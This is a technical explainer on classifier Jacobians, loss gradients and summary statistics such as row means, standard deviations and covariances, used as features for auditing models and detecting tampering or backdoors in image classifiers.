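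A paper that reports "the norm of the loss gradient" should therefore state which label it used, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do by including the true class in the definition. It should also state which output it differentiated. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods for explaining predictions often fail to distinguish between logits and probabilities, and that the results of gradient-based methods vary considerably with this choice. The gradient of the probability p_c is −p_c times the loss gradient for class c, so it saturates too.

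### The same function added to every logit

The softmax cancels any amount added equally to all the logits, even one that varies with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) to every logit therefore changes J but not the loss gradient. Every row of J gains the gradient of g, while the probabilities and the loss stay the same at every input.

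In the example, let g(x) = 3x₂, which adds (0, 3, 0, 0) to each row:

| | Original row | New row |
|---|---|---|
| Logit 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| Logit 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 4, −1, −1) |
| Logit 3 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 4, 1, 1) |

The second entry of the loss gradient is now −0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.3, as before. But the Frobenius norm of J has risen from 3.46 to 7.14, and every logit now appears to depend mainly on the top-right pixel. The two networks give the same probabilities for every image, so any feature computed from the uncentred J can differ between two classifiers that behave identically.

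In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, by adding to every logit ten times the summed activations in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, which uses derivatives with respect to internal activations to highlight the parts of an image that matter for a class. With logit derivatives, the heatmaps highlighted the top-left corner whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. The added term did not change the heatmaps computed from the probabilities. Further training would not remove the term, because the loss does not depend on it.

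The shared part of J in an unaltered network is its average row, which depends on the last layer's weights averaged over the classes, because that layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Neural Mechanics* that training by infinitesimally small steps leaves the sum of these weights over the classes at its initial value. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the sum shrink exponentially towards zero. Their measurements on a 16-layer network closely followed the prediction. By their formula, after 39,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves about 68% of the initial sum, while 0.005 leaves practically nothing.

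With random weights in the last layer, the shared part accounts on average for 1/K of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm, or 10% for ten logits. It is therefore likely to be modest in many ordinary classifiers, although its size can vary with training settings. In a model from an untrusted supplier, it can be any size.

This manipulation doesn't change the loss gradient, but others can. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss. The function 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001 in size, but its slope reaches 1. Two models with nearly equal losses can therefore have very different loss gradients.

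### Subtracting the average row

The repair is to subtract the average row of J from every row. Since a shared term raises the average by the same amount as each row, it drops out. The average row in the example is (1.33, 0.67, 0, 0), or (1.33, 3.67, 0, 0) after the shift, and both versions give the same centred matrix:

| | Centred row |
|---|---|
| Logit 1 | (0.67, −0.67, 0, 0) |
| Logit 2 | (−0.33, 0.33, −1, −1) |
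| Logit 3 | (−0.33, 0.33, 1, 1) |

The squared Frobenius norm drops from 12 to 5.33, so more than half of it came from the shared part. Centring doesn't affect the loss gradient. Subtracting the mean logit from every logit before differentiating gives the same centred Jacobian.

Other ways of removing what the rows have in common don't necessarily solve the problem. *CASE* (2025), a method for making class-specific heatmaps, averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points along this average. For row 1 of the example, with classes 2 and 3 as the confused ones, this gives (1, −1, 0, 0) before the shift and (1.18, −0.29, 0, 0) after it. Subtracting the average of rows 2 and 3 instead gives (1, −1, 0, 0) both times.

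Centring J discards information if the part shared by all its rows is meaningful. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) treat the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical an input is of the training data. Its gradient is the probability-weighted average of the rows of J, which is (1.7, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1) in the example. They trained networks to fit this density to the data and used the length of the gradient to flag unusual inputs. Adding g(x) to every logit adds g(x) to the log-density, so centring J would change the gradient they use.

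It is less clear how much this omission matters for ordinary classifiers, because cross-entropy training doesn't require the logits to represent a density. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients often look meaningful because the logits come to resemble a density anyway. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that the gradients became better explanations when training improved this density's match with the data, and worse ones when training reduced it. However, their ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so the shared part of its Jacobian would be a poor guide to which images are typical.

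In an audit of an untrusted model, it is better to keep the average row as a separate feature than to discard it, because an unusually large average row could result from the kind of tampering that Lerma and Lucas demonstrated.

### Complementary or redundant features

J and the probabilities determine the loss gradient for any label, so it adds no information to them. We can recover the centred Jacobian from the loss gradients for all K labels by subtracting their average from each one and reversing the signs. A single loss gradient is enough only when there are two classes and the probabilities are known. With more classes, it gives only one combination of the row differences.

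Most diagnostic features are short summaries, though, and a summary of J usually doesn't determine the loss gradient. In the example, the Frobenius norm of J is 3.46 at both sets of probabilities, while the length of the loss gradient for class 1 falls from 0.45 to 0.003. The two numbers are complementary because the norm measures the sensitivity of the logits, while the gradient's length also depends on confidence. When computed with true labels, the loss gradient also contains information about mistakes that J alone lacks.

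If the differences between rows are similar in size across inputs, however, the length of the loss gradient depends mostly on 1 − p_c, which requires only a forward pass. An experiment testing whether the loss gradient detects something should therefore include the softmax probability as a baseline. Another check is to divide the loss gradient by 1 − p_c. In the example, this gives lengths of 1.49 and 1.41, so nearly all of the original difference was due to confidence. The division fails when the probability has rounded to 1.

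A backward pass from the difference between two logits avoids the problem. It takes the same amount of computation as a loss gradient, doesn't saturate, and cancels any function added to both logits, but multiplying all the logits by a constant still rescales it. Croce and Hein remove that dependence by dividing the difference between the correct logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. This requires at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to adapt the formula for their ballot classifiers, which had only two classes.

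## Row means and standard deviations as a summary

For the image classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten logits, J has 30,720 entries at every input. That is far too many features for a meta-classifier with only a few hundred example models to learn from, and networks with different inputs or classes have Jacobians of different shapes. One simple way to shorten J is to replace each row with its mean and its standard deviation:

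μₖ = (1/d) Σᵢ Jₖᵢ

σₖ² = (1/d) Σᵢ (Jₖᵢ − μₖ)²

Ten logits then need only 20 numbers.

### A uniform shift and everything else

If every input number rises by the same small amount e, logit k changes by e times the sum of row k. The sum is d times the mean, so

change in logit k ≈ e × d × μₖ

For an image, the row mean therefore measures how the logit responds to overall brightness. The row standard deviation, σₖ, measures how strongly the logit can respond to the rest of an input change. Any input change splits into a uniform shift, equal to the average of its entries, and a remainder whose entries sum to zero. The logit's response to the remainder depends only on how the row's entries deviate from their mean, and a remainder of length 1 can change the logit by at most √d × σₖ.

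The two numbers also determine the length of the row. Writing each entry as the mean plus a deviation and squaring gives a cross term, which disappears because the deviations add up to zero. What is left is

‖row k‖² = d(μₖ² + σₖ²)

The three rows of the example matrix all have the same norm but different means and standard deviations:

| Row | Norm | Mean | Standard deviation | Change when all pixels rise by 0.1 |
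|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Independent pixel noise disturbs all three logits equally, so we could not distinguish these rows in an experiment with noise alone. The mean divided by √(μₖ² + σₖ²) is the cosine of the angle between the row and the all-ones vector. For these rows, the angles are 60, 90 and 0 degrees.

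With thousands of inputs, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector. If a row points in a random direction, its squared cosine with that vector averages 1/d, so for 3,072 inputs the mean is typically about 1/55 the size of the standard deviation. The standard deviation is then almost exactly the norm divided by √d, and the pair adds little information beyond the norm. But a small mean can still matter, because the response to a uniform shift is proportional to d times the mean. The feature √d × μₖ/σₖ is easier to read. Its size is typically around 1 for a random row and is 55 if the all-ones (brightness) direction accounts for half of the row's squared norm.

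The brightness interpretation holds only to first order, and brightening a whole digit image by even one grey level would usually move it out of a linear region as small as those Lee and colleagues measured. Brightening the image and running the network again shows whether the predicted change is still accurate.

### Different rows with the same numbers

The rows that share a given mean and standard deviation form a sphere of radius √d × σₖ around the row whose entries all equal that mean. The summary does not record where on the sphere a row lies.

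The rows (1.366, 1.366, −0.366, −0.366) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.866. Raising the top-left pixel by 0.1 changes the logit by 0.137 with the first row and by 0.2 with the second. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1, the logit can change more with the first row (by up to 0.346) than with the second (by up to 0.2).

The gap grows with the number of inputs. A row with a single entry of 1 and 3,071 zeros has a mean of 0.0003 and a standard deviation of 0.018, and a row of small random entries can match both. Changing the most influential pixel by 1 moves the logit by 1 for the first row and by about 0.06 for the second. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can move the logit by ε for the first row and by about 44ε for the second. A reader therefore can't tell from the mean and standard deviation which logit is easier to attack, or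 whether a logit depends on one pixel or on the whole image.

The mean and standard deviation also discard position. The row (1, 1, −1, −1) compares the top of the image with the bottom. Swapping the top-right and bottom-left pixels gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which compares left with right. Both rows have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as does (−1, −1, 1, 1), which responds to every change in the opposite way from the first row.

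The relations between rows are a separate loss. Consider two classifiers with two logits each:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.83, 0 |
| Network B | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2, 2 |

All four rows have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In network A, the two logits always move together, so to first order no input change alters the gap between them, and the prediction is stable. In network B, raising the top-right pixel by 0.1 and lowering the bottom-left one by 0.1 changes the gap by 0.4. The row means and standard deviations therefore don't show whether small input changes can alter a classifier's prediction.

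Adding the covariances between rows to the summary distinguishes the two networks. The covariance of two rows is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and it is 1 in network A and 0 in network B. The dot product of rows k and l is d times the sum of their covariance and μₖμₗ, so the means, standard deviations and covariances determine JJᵀ and therefore the singular values of J. Ten logits have 45 covariances, which brings the summary to 65 numbers. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 covariances, so a detector would need to condense them further.

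### The mean and spread of the loss gradient

The same two statistics apply to the loss gradient, which is one vector and so gives one mean and one standard deviation. It is the sum of the rows of J with weights pₖ − yₖ, and averaging is linear, so its mean is the same weighted sum of the row means. With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and class 1 as the label, the weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mean is

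−0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.05

The loss gradient from earlier, (−0.3, 0.3, −0.1, −0.1), also has a mean of −0.05. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.1 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

The spread is different, because the variance of a weighted sum includes a term for every pair of rows:

variance = Σₖ Σₗ (pₖ − yₖ)(pₗ − yₗ)Cₖₗ

Here Cₖₗ is the covariance of rows k and l, and Cₖₖ is σₖ². In the example, rows 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.5 and the other two pairs have a covariance of 0. The variance is 0.0675 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.0475, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22. Without the covariance term, it would be 0.33. Networks A and B have the same row statistics, but when both probabilities are one half, the loss gradient has a standard deviation of 0 in A and 0.71 in B. The spread of the loss gradient can't be calculated from the row statistics alone, so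 it should be saved separately.

Centring J removes any function added equally to all the logits, but it raises the same difficulty. In the example, adding 3x₂ to every logit changes the first row's mean from 0.5 to 1.25 and its standard deviation from 0.87 to 1.30, while the classifier's probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average of the row means afterwards gives centred means of 0, −0.5 and 0.5, with or without the addition. The standard deviations of the centred rows, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.55, also depend on the covariances between the original rows, so they can't be computed from the row means and standard deviations alone. The safest order is to subtract the mean logit from every logit first, then differentiate and compute the statistics.

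### Estimating the statistics without building J

One forward-mode pass gives every row mean. A pass that starts from the all-ones vector returns J times that vector, which is the list of row sums, and dividing these by d gives the means. In the example, the row sums are 2, 0 and 4.

A backward pass from the sum of the logits looks similar but sums each column of the Jacobian instead. For the example it returns (4, 2, 0, 0), from which the individual row means cannot be recovered. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proves that in ReLU-type networks this vector is the "centroid" of the current linear region, one of the parameters that describe how the network divides up its input space.

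The row norms of the Jacobian J can be estimated by multiplying J by random vectors. If v has d independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the k-th entry of Jv is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖row k‖², so its square equals the squared row norm on average. The standard deviation of this square is √2 times its mean, so averaging over m independent draws gives a relative error of about √(2/m), or 20% for 50 draws and 10% for 200. The relative error in the norm itself is about half as large.

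*Make the most of what you have* (Epperly, 2025) proves almost the same error for random vectors of fixed length and notes that it does not depend on the size of the matrix. The paper compares this with a method that multiplies a random vector by Jᵀ and then by J. That method needs two passes per draw, and its error also depends on how much each row overlaps the others. If all K rows are identical, the bound on its mean squared error is about K times as large.

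The random vector has to be on the input side, because random weights on the logits mix all the rows together and so give only the total. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses random logit weights in the same way as Varga and colleagues.

Random directions are of little use for ten logits, because ten backward passes give J exactly. They become useful when K is in the hundreds or more. With 1,000 classes, 200 forward passes give every squared row norm to within about 10%, while exact values take 1,000 backward passes. Software can also process many directions at once. In an example from the JAX documentation, pushing 128 directions through a small function took 80 milliseconds one at a time and 1.3 milliseconds together. If only the average over many inputs matters, one direction per input may be enough. With 100 inputs whose row norms are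 similar, the relative error of the average squared norm is about 14%.

One could estimate the variance σₖ² by dividing the estimated squared norm by d and subtracting μₖ². This works badly when a row is nearly uniform, since it subtracts two almost equal numbers, one of them noisy. For the row (1, 1, 1, 1), the variance is 0, but the estimate would often be negative. A technique used by Walker and colleagues avoids this problem. They remove the direction of the input from each random vector v before multiplying by J, so that the result measures only the response to the other directions. Removing the all-ones direction instead, by subtracting from v the average of its entries, makes the expected square of entry k of the result equal to dσₖ². For (1, 1, 1, 1), the result is then 0 on every draw.

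Random signs can help distinguish a spiked row from a diffuse one. Gaussian directions can't, however many one draws, because the distribution of the responses depends only on the row's norm. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the row (2, 0, 0, 0) gives a response of 2 or −2, whose square is always 4. The row (1.366, 1.366, −0.366, −0.366) also gives a squared response of 4 on average, but with a variance of 18. The difference follows from a formula in Epperly, in which the variance under random signs depends only on the products of different entries. These products are all zero for a row with a single non-zero entry. The passes used to estimate the norm can therefore also provide some information about concentration, if one keeps the individual responses.

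These statistics can also be estimated by querying the model, without computing derivatives. Adding a small amount e to each of the image's d input values and dividing the change in each logit by e × d gives an estimate of the row mean. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) estimates the squared Frobenius norm from the change in a network's outputs under small Gaussian noise, and keeping the logits separate gives the row norms. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) tested this relation on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 noise draws. For small noise, the logits varied about as much as the row norms predicted.

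### Combining inputs

Judging a model usually involves many inputs, so it matters whether the Jacobians are averaged before or after computing the standard deviation. Suppose a row is (1, 1, −1, −1) at one input and (−1, −1, 1, 1) at another. Averaging the two Jacobians first gives a row of zeros, with standard deviation 0. Computing the standard deviation at each input and then averaging gives 1, which better describes a logit that responds strongly to changes in either input.

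Row means can be averaged over inputs before or after taking the mean of each row with the same result, but opposite signs cancel. If the row is (1, 1, 1, 1) at one input and (−1, −1, −1, −1) at the other, the average mean is 0. Pooling all eight entries gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as for a logit that responds only to a pattern and does not respond to brightness. It is better to record the mean and standard deviation of each statistic over the inputs, which takes four numbers per logit instead of two.

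Rare behaviour also has little effect on an average. If a row norm is ten times its usual size on 1% of the inputs, the average rises by only 9%, while the maximum rises tenfold. A histogram is a compromise between the two. *PerD* (2022), a backdoor detector for language tasks, records how much a perturbation changes a model's confidence on each clean sample and uses the histogram of these changes as the model's signature. A meta-classifier can also learn how to combine the inputs, as in a TrojAI detector described by Reese and colleagues, which took flattened Jacobians from a set of clean inputs and ignored their order.

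Row statistics can help judge a single input only if they vary between inputs, and in a network without activation functions J is the same everywhere. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) found this problem in a published experiment that used a purely linear network to test "variance of gradients", a score that tracks how an example's input gradients vary during training. In such a network, every example must get the same score. For linear models, the benchmark therefore differentiated the softmax probability instead of the logit, and this score did help find mislabelled examples. A ReLU network has a milder version of the problem, since all inputs in one linear region share the same row statistics.

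### Class order and size

The K pairs follow the order of the classes, which is arbitrary. If two models number their classes differently, the third pair might describe cats in one and lorries in the other. The pairs can be sorted, for example by standard deviation, as long as each mean stays with its own standard deviation. If the same class stands out at every input, sorting should come after averaging over inputs, because sorting at each input first would mix classes together. For questions about individual predictions, it is more natural to put the predicted class first, then the runner-up, and so on.

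Taking the maximum over classes also removes the dependence on class order. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) computes one statistic per class from a model's output probabilities, flags the model if the largest exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the backdoor's target. The same step would work for derivatives. A maximum suits a problem that affects one class, because averaging over 1,000 classes would reduce that class's excess to a thousandth. But the maximum of 1,000 numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of ten even when nothing is wrong, so models with different numbers of classes need different thresholds.

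Differences in d are harder to handle. Suppose a classifier for 32-by-32 images also accepts 64-by-64 ones, by first averaging each block of four pixels. The larger images have four times as many derivatives, each a quarter as large. The mean and standard deviation both fall to a quarter, and the row norm is halved, although the classifier has not changed. Multiplying the mean and standard deviation by d corrects for this, but not for other differences, such as a border of unused pixels, which lowers the mean but leaves the sum and norm of each row unchanged. When possible, it is simpler to start from the same images for every model, treat any resizing or cropping as part of the network, and differentiate with respect to the original pixels.

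### When a uniform shift means something

Separating the row mean from the rest of the row is useful if adding the same amount to every input is a meaningful change. In a greyscale image, this raises the brightness. In a colour image, the effect depends on how the channels are scaled. Hoffman and colleagues follow the usual practice for ImageNet and divide the red, green and blue values by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These divisors are so similar that adding the same amount to every scaled value changes almost nothing but the brightness. If the divisors differed more, it would also change the colour.

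Instead of the all-ones vector, a forward pass can start from a vector with ones in the red channel and zeros elsewhere, so three passes give a separate mean for each colour. Also splitting the image into sixteen blocks gives 48 means per logit, which preserve some information about position. As the groups get smaller, the summary approaches J itself.

For tabular data, a uniform shift of the inputs usually has no meaning. Suppose a credit model's logit rises by 0.03 per year of age and by 0.00002 per dollar of income. The row mean and standard deviation are both about 0.015. If income is in thousands of dollars instead, the derivatives become 0.03 and 0.02, and the mean and standard deviation become 0.025 and 0.005. The same model now appears to respond much more uniformly to its inputs. Walker and colleagues point out that the columns of a table differ in meaning, scale and distribution,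 which makes it difficult to define a natural distance between its rows.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives the columns a common unit, but the row mean still depends on arbitrary coding choices. Replacing a column for "owns a home" with one for "does not own a home" reverses the sign of one derivative, which changes the row's mean and standard deviation but not its norm. The row norm is therefore the safer feature for standardised tables.

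### Other ways to condense J

Each of the following summaries can separate some of the cases above:

| Summary | Numbers for 10 logits and 3,072 inputs | Brightness or pattern? | Spiked or diffuse row? | Network A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row norms | 10 | no | no | no |
| Row means and standard deviations | 20 | yes | no | no |
| The same, plus row covariances | 65 | yes | no | yes |
| Row norms and sums of absolute values | 20 | no | yes | no |
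| First four moments of each row | 40 | yes | yes | no |
| Singular values | 10 | no | no | yes |
| All of J | 30,720 | yes | yes | yes |

The ratio of the sum of a row's absolute values to the row's norm measures sparsity. Hoffman and colleagues note that for the whole K × d Jacobian, the sum of absolute values lies between the Frobenius norm and √(Kd) times that norm. For a single row, the upper limit is √d times the row norm. Dividing the sum by this limit gives 0.5 for (2, 0, 0, 0) and 0.87 for (1.366, 1.366, −0.366, −0.366). The contrast is much sharper with 3,072 inputs, where the result is 0.02 for a row with a single nonzero entry and 0.8 for a row of random Gaussian entries.

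Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by σₖ⁴, is even more sensitive. It is about 3 for the Gaussian row and about 3,070 for the spike. A few entries can dominate it, so it is likely to be unstable from one input to the next. If J has already been computed exactly, these extra statistics require almost no further computation.

Singular values depend on all the rows jointly. Walker and colleagues condense them into an effective rank, the sum of their squares divided by the largest square, which is 1 for network A and 2 for network B. They also compare the most sensitive input direction with the input itself. They prove that classifiers in which every row of J is a multiple of the input x are optimal under certain limits on the size of J and the biases. In such a classifier, the mean and standard deviation of each row are the brightness and contrast of the image, scaled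 by one number per logit. An experiment on row statistics should therefore include the image's own mean and standard deviation as a baseline, because the row statistics may partly reflect the image itself.

Jacobians can also be used to choose which input directions a summary keeps. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, October 2026) used such a "Jacobian lens" to measure how different two images look to people. It differentiated the final output of DINOv2-S, a network that turns images into feature vectors, with respect to the 384 features of each image patch after the first of twelve blocks. It then averaged JᵀJ over patches and images. Unlike terms in an average of J, these can't cancel, because JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues. The 64 most sensitive directions accounted for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. Finding them took 100 unlabelled images, random weights on the outputs and 35 seconds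 on one graphics processor. Repeating the fit with new random choices gave nearly the same subspace. On a standard set of distorted photographs, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.784 with all 384 directions to 0.850 with the 64.

The lens preserves the directions that matter, which row statistics discard, but it doesn't record which output responded. It would be harder to build for a classifier's raw pixels, because the averaged matrix for 3,072 inputs has 9.4 million entries and the sensitive pixels move whenever the object moves. Saini and colleagues could average over positions because their features mean the same thing in every patch. One of their results is also relevant to row means. Around one photograph, their distance was much less sensitive to a change in brightness than to noise of the same energy, and the predicted curve of equal distance was an ellipse about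 three times as long as it was wide. If classifiers behave similarly, their row means will be small, and the standard deviations will contain most of the information. However, this result comes from one image and one network, and the derivatives are not those of logits.

Literature searches in December 2026 found no paper that uses exactly this summary, the mean and standard deviation of each row, or tests it against the full Jacobian. The closest work is by Erichson and colleagues, whose formula for the effect of noise contains the row norms. They also map each pixel's largest derivative over all classes and colours, which preserves the pixel's position but not the class. In a backdoored network, their map highlighted the pixels of the trigger, a small patch in one corner, which no row statistic could have located.

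A simple, direct test would be to train the same meta-classifier on the row norms, then add the means, then the covariances between rows, and finally use all of J, with the same models and inputs each time. Correlations between input gradients, which researchers have also used to rank candidate architectures, could be added too. With ten classes, J takes little compute, so the main reason to prefer a short summary is the small number of example models. One TrojAI round had 12 training models, which are too few to support even 20 features without strong regularisation.

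## Jacobian statistics of ordinary trained networks

An unusual Jacobian is evidence of a problem only if sound networks rarely have one, so anyone building a detector needs to know how much Jacobians normally vary. In the founding survey, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen settings. The networks had 2 to 65 layers of up to 65,536 neurons, and differed in activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the scale of their initial weights.

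Their main statistic is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, rather than the logits, averaged over test images. They mention in a footnote that the norm of the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well. Their results therefore can't simply be carried over to J.

### Near the training data and away from it

To see how sensitivity depends on the input, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along three ellipses in input space. The first ellipse was random and almost certainly passed far from any real digit. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the third through three images of the same digit. The norm was roughly uniform on the random ellipse. On the other two, it dropped sharply near each training image and rose again between them, and it rose more when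 the images showed different digits.

Confidence could explain some of this, since the derivatives of the probabilities shrink when the softmax saturates. But the researchers also counted how often neurons switched on or off along each path, which doesn't involve the softmax. Neurons switched less often near the training images too, so J itself changes less often there.

An audit should compare two models on the same realistic inputs. Random noise is convenient because it needs no data, but the Jacobian on noise describes a part of the function that training barely constrained.

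### Sensitivity and test accuracy

For the comparison with test accuracy, Novak and colleagues kept only networks that had fitted their training data almost perfectly. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10, all with 100% training accuracy, and 2,097 for CIFAR-100, with at least 99.9%. For these networks, the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, is nearly equal to the test error. Networks with a larger Jacobian norm had a larger gap. The same relation held in a smaller experiment on four data sets, with 1,152 combinations of width, depth, activation function and random seed for each. The number of neuron switches did not predict the gap well across networks of different sizes, because it depends heavily on the number of neurons.

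They also trained pairs of networks that differed in one setting. The generalization gap was smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with random shifts and flips of the training images than without them, with ReLU than with a saturating activation function, and with small batches than with the full data set. In every case the setting with the smaller gap also had the smaller Jacobian norm.

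These pairs show that the training setting affects both quantities, but not that a lower norm causes better generalisation. A network trained on random labels will fail on test images whatever its Jacobian looks like, because there was nothing to learn. Novak and colleagues conjecture that large networks tend to end up less sensitive because they have more ways to fit the data, including more robust ones, but say that this needs further work.

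The survey is also limited to fully connected image classifiers without biases. It warns against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where small input changes may rightly have large effects.

### Single test images

The norm also varies between test images, and one can mostly predict how from the probability p on the correct class. The gradient of p with respect to the input is −p times the loss gradient, which is roughly proportional to 1 − p. Assuming that all logit rows have about the same length R, Novak and colleagues find that for ten classes the length of the gradient of p is between about 1.05 and 1.41 times R × p(1 − p).

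| Probability on the correct class | Cross-entropy loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The gradient is largest when the network's prediction is uncertain, and it is as small for confident mistakes as for confident correct answers. Their measurements of the full Jacobian of the probabilities showed a similar pattern. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, so a low norm doesn't rule out a mistake.

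The derivation leaves out the overlap between rows. In the running example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, every row has length 2, as the assumption requires, and the formula without overlaps gives a length of 0.52 for the gradient of the first probability. The actual length is 0.31, because row 1 points partly in the same direction as the other two, so some terms cancel. Overlaps average out in very wide random networks, and the bounds fitted the CIFAR-10 measurements well, but a trained network with similar classes could fall outside those bounds.

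The same formula suggests a simpler explanation for part of the correlation with test accuracy, namely differences in confidence. Suppose two networks have logit rows of the same length everywhere. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on 90% of test images and 0.5 on the other 10%, while for the second the split is 70% and 30%. The second network's average norm is about three times as high, although its logits are no more sensitive, and it will probably also make more mistakes. This would fit the finding that the logit Jacobian was less predictive. Any claim that the norm predicts generalisation therefore needs average confidence on test images as a baseline.

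### Geometric complexity and margins

In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) defined geometric complexity as the average of ‖J‖² over the training inputs, with J again the Jacobian of the logits. In the running example, ‖J‖² is 12 when all four pixels equal 1, and 8 after the first pixel falls to 0.2 and turns off a neuron, so the geometric complexity over these two inputs is 10. They argued from theory and experiments that many common training choices keep this number low, including weight penalties, added noise and how the weights are initialised.

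If that is right, ordinary training normally produces a moderate logit Jacobian, even without an explicit penalty on J, and the normal values depend on the training recipe. Because each of these choices can also affect test accuracy in other ways, a correlation between geometric complexity and accuracy is not evidence that one causes the other.

Theoretical bounds on generalisation usually don't treat sensitivity in isolation. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, review a standard bound for ReLU networks in which the gap grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the margin, the lead of the correct logit over the next highest. The product is an upper limit on how far any input change can be stretched. In the running example it is 3.24, while the largest singular value of J is 2.61. Unlike J,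 the ratio of this product to the margin doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, which is another reason to correct J for that scale before comparing models. (The "sensitivity matrix" that Yi and colleagues introduce themselves is about changes to the weights, so it isn't an input-output Jacobian.)

### Correlations between images in untrained networks

Researchers have also tried to use an untrained network's Jacobian to predict its accuracy after training. Architecture search looks for the best network design among thousands of candidates, and training each one takes a lot of compute. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring each candidate in seconds, while its weights are still random. Only the first of the paper's three versions computes the score from derivatives.

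In June 2020 the score worked as follows. For each image in a small batch, one backward pass from the sum of the logits gives a row of d derivatives. Subtracting each row's mean and dividing by its standard deviation makes it possible to compute the correlation between every pair of images. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix, then

score = −Σᵢ (ln λᵢ + 1/λᵢ)

with a tiny constant added to each eigenvalue to avoid dividing by zero. *Towards Less Constrained Macro-Neural Architecture Search* (2022) describes the same kind of scoring as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the comparison is with uncorrelated rows. For two images with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. The score is −2 if r = 0, −2.38 if r = 0.5 and −8.87 if r = 0.9. High scores go to networks that respond differently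 to different images, on the theory that such networks will find it easier to tell the images apart.

The score is almost the reverse of the summary by row means and standard deviations, because it discards both and keeps only the pattern. It is also unaffected by the scale of the logits. But the gradient of the summed logits is K times the average row of J, which doesn't affect the softmax output. That probably does little harm with random weights, where the average row is much like any other combination of rows. In a trained network, especially one from an untrusted supplier, this gradient would be a poor choice.

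By the final version of June 2021, Mellor and colleagues had replaced the derivatives with on-off patterns. Each image gets a binary code with one digit per ReLU neuron. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix whose entries are the number of matching digits for each pair of images. In the running example, the all-ones image has the code 111, and lowering its first pixel to 0.2 changes the code to 011. The matrix is (3, 2; 2, 3), its determinant is 5 and the score is 1.61. If two images have identical codes, the determinant is zero and the score is the lowest possible.

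They justify the codes by arguing that two images with the same code lie in the same linear region and are therefore difficult for the network to separate. Computing the codes also takes only a forward pass. The abstract of the first version mentions one collection of trained networks, NAS-Bench-201, but the final abstract lists four.

In the final version, the new score's Kendall's τ with trained accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 was 0.57 for CIFAR-10 and 0.61 for CIFAR-100. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.57 means that the score ranks about 79% of pairs of networks correctly. On NAS-Bench-101, τ was only 0.29, or 64% of pairs. Replacing the images with random noise changed the general trend very little, which suggests that the score measures the architecture rather than its fit to the data.

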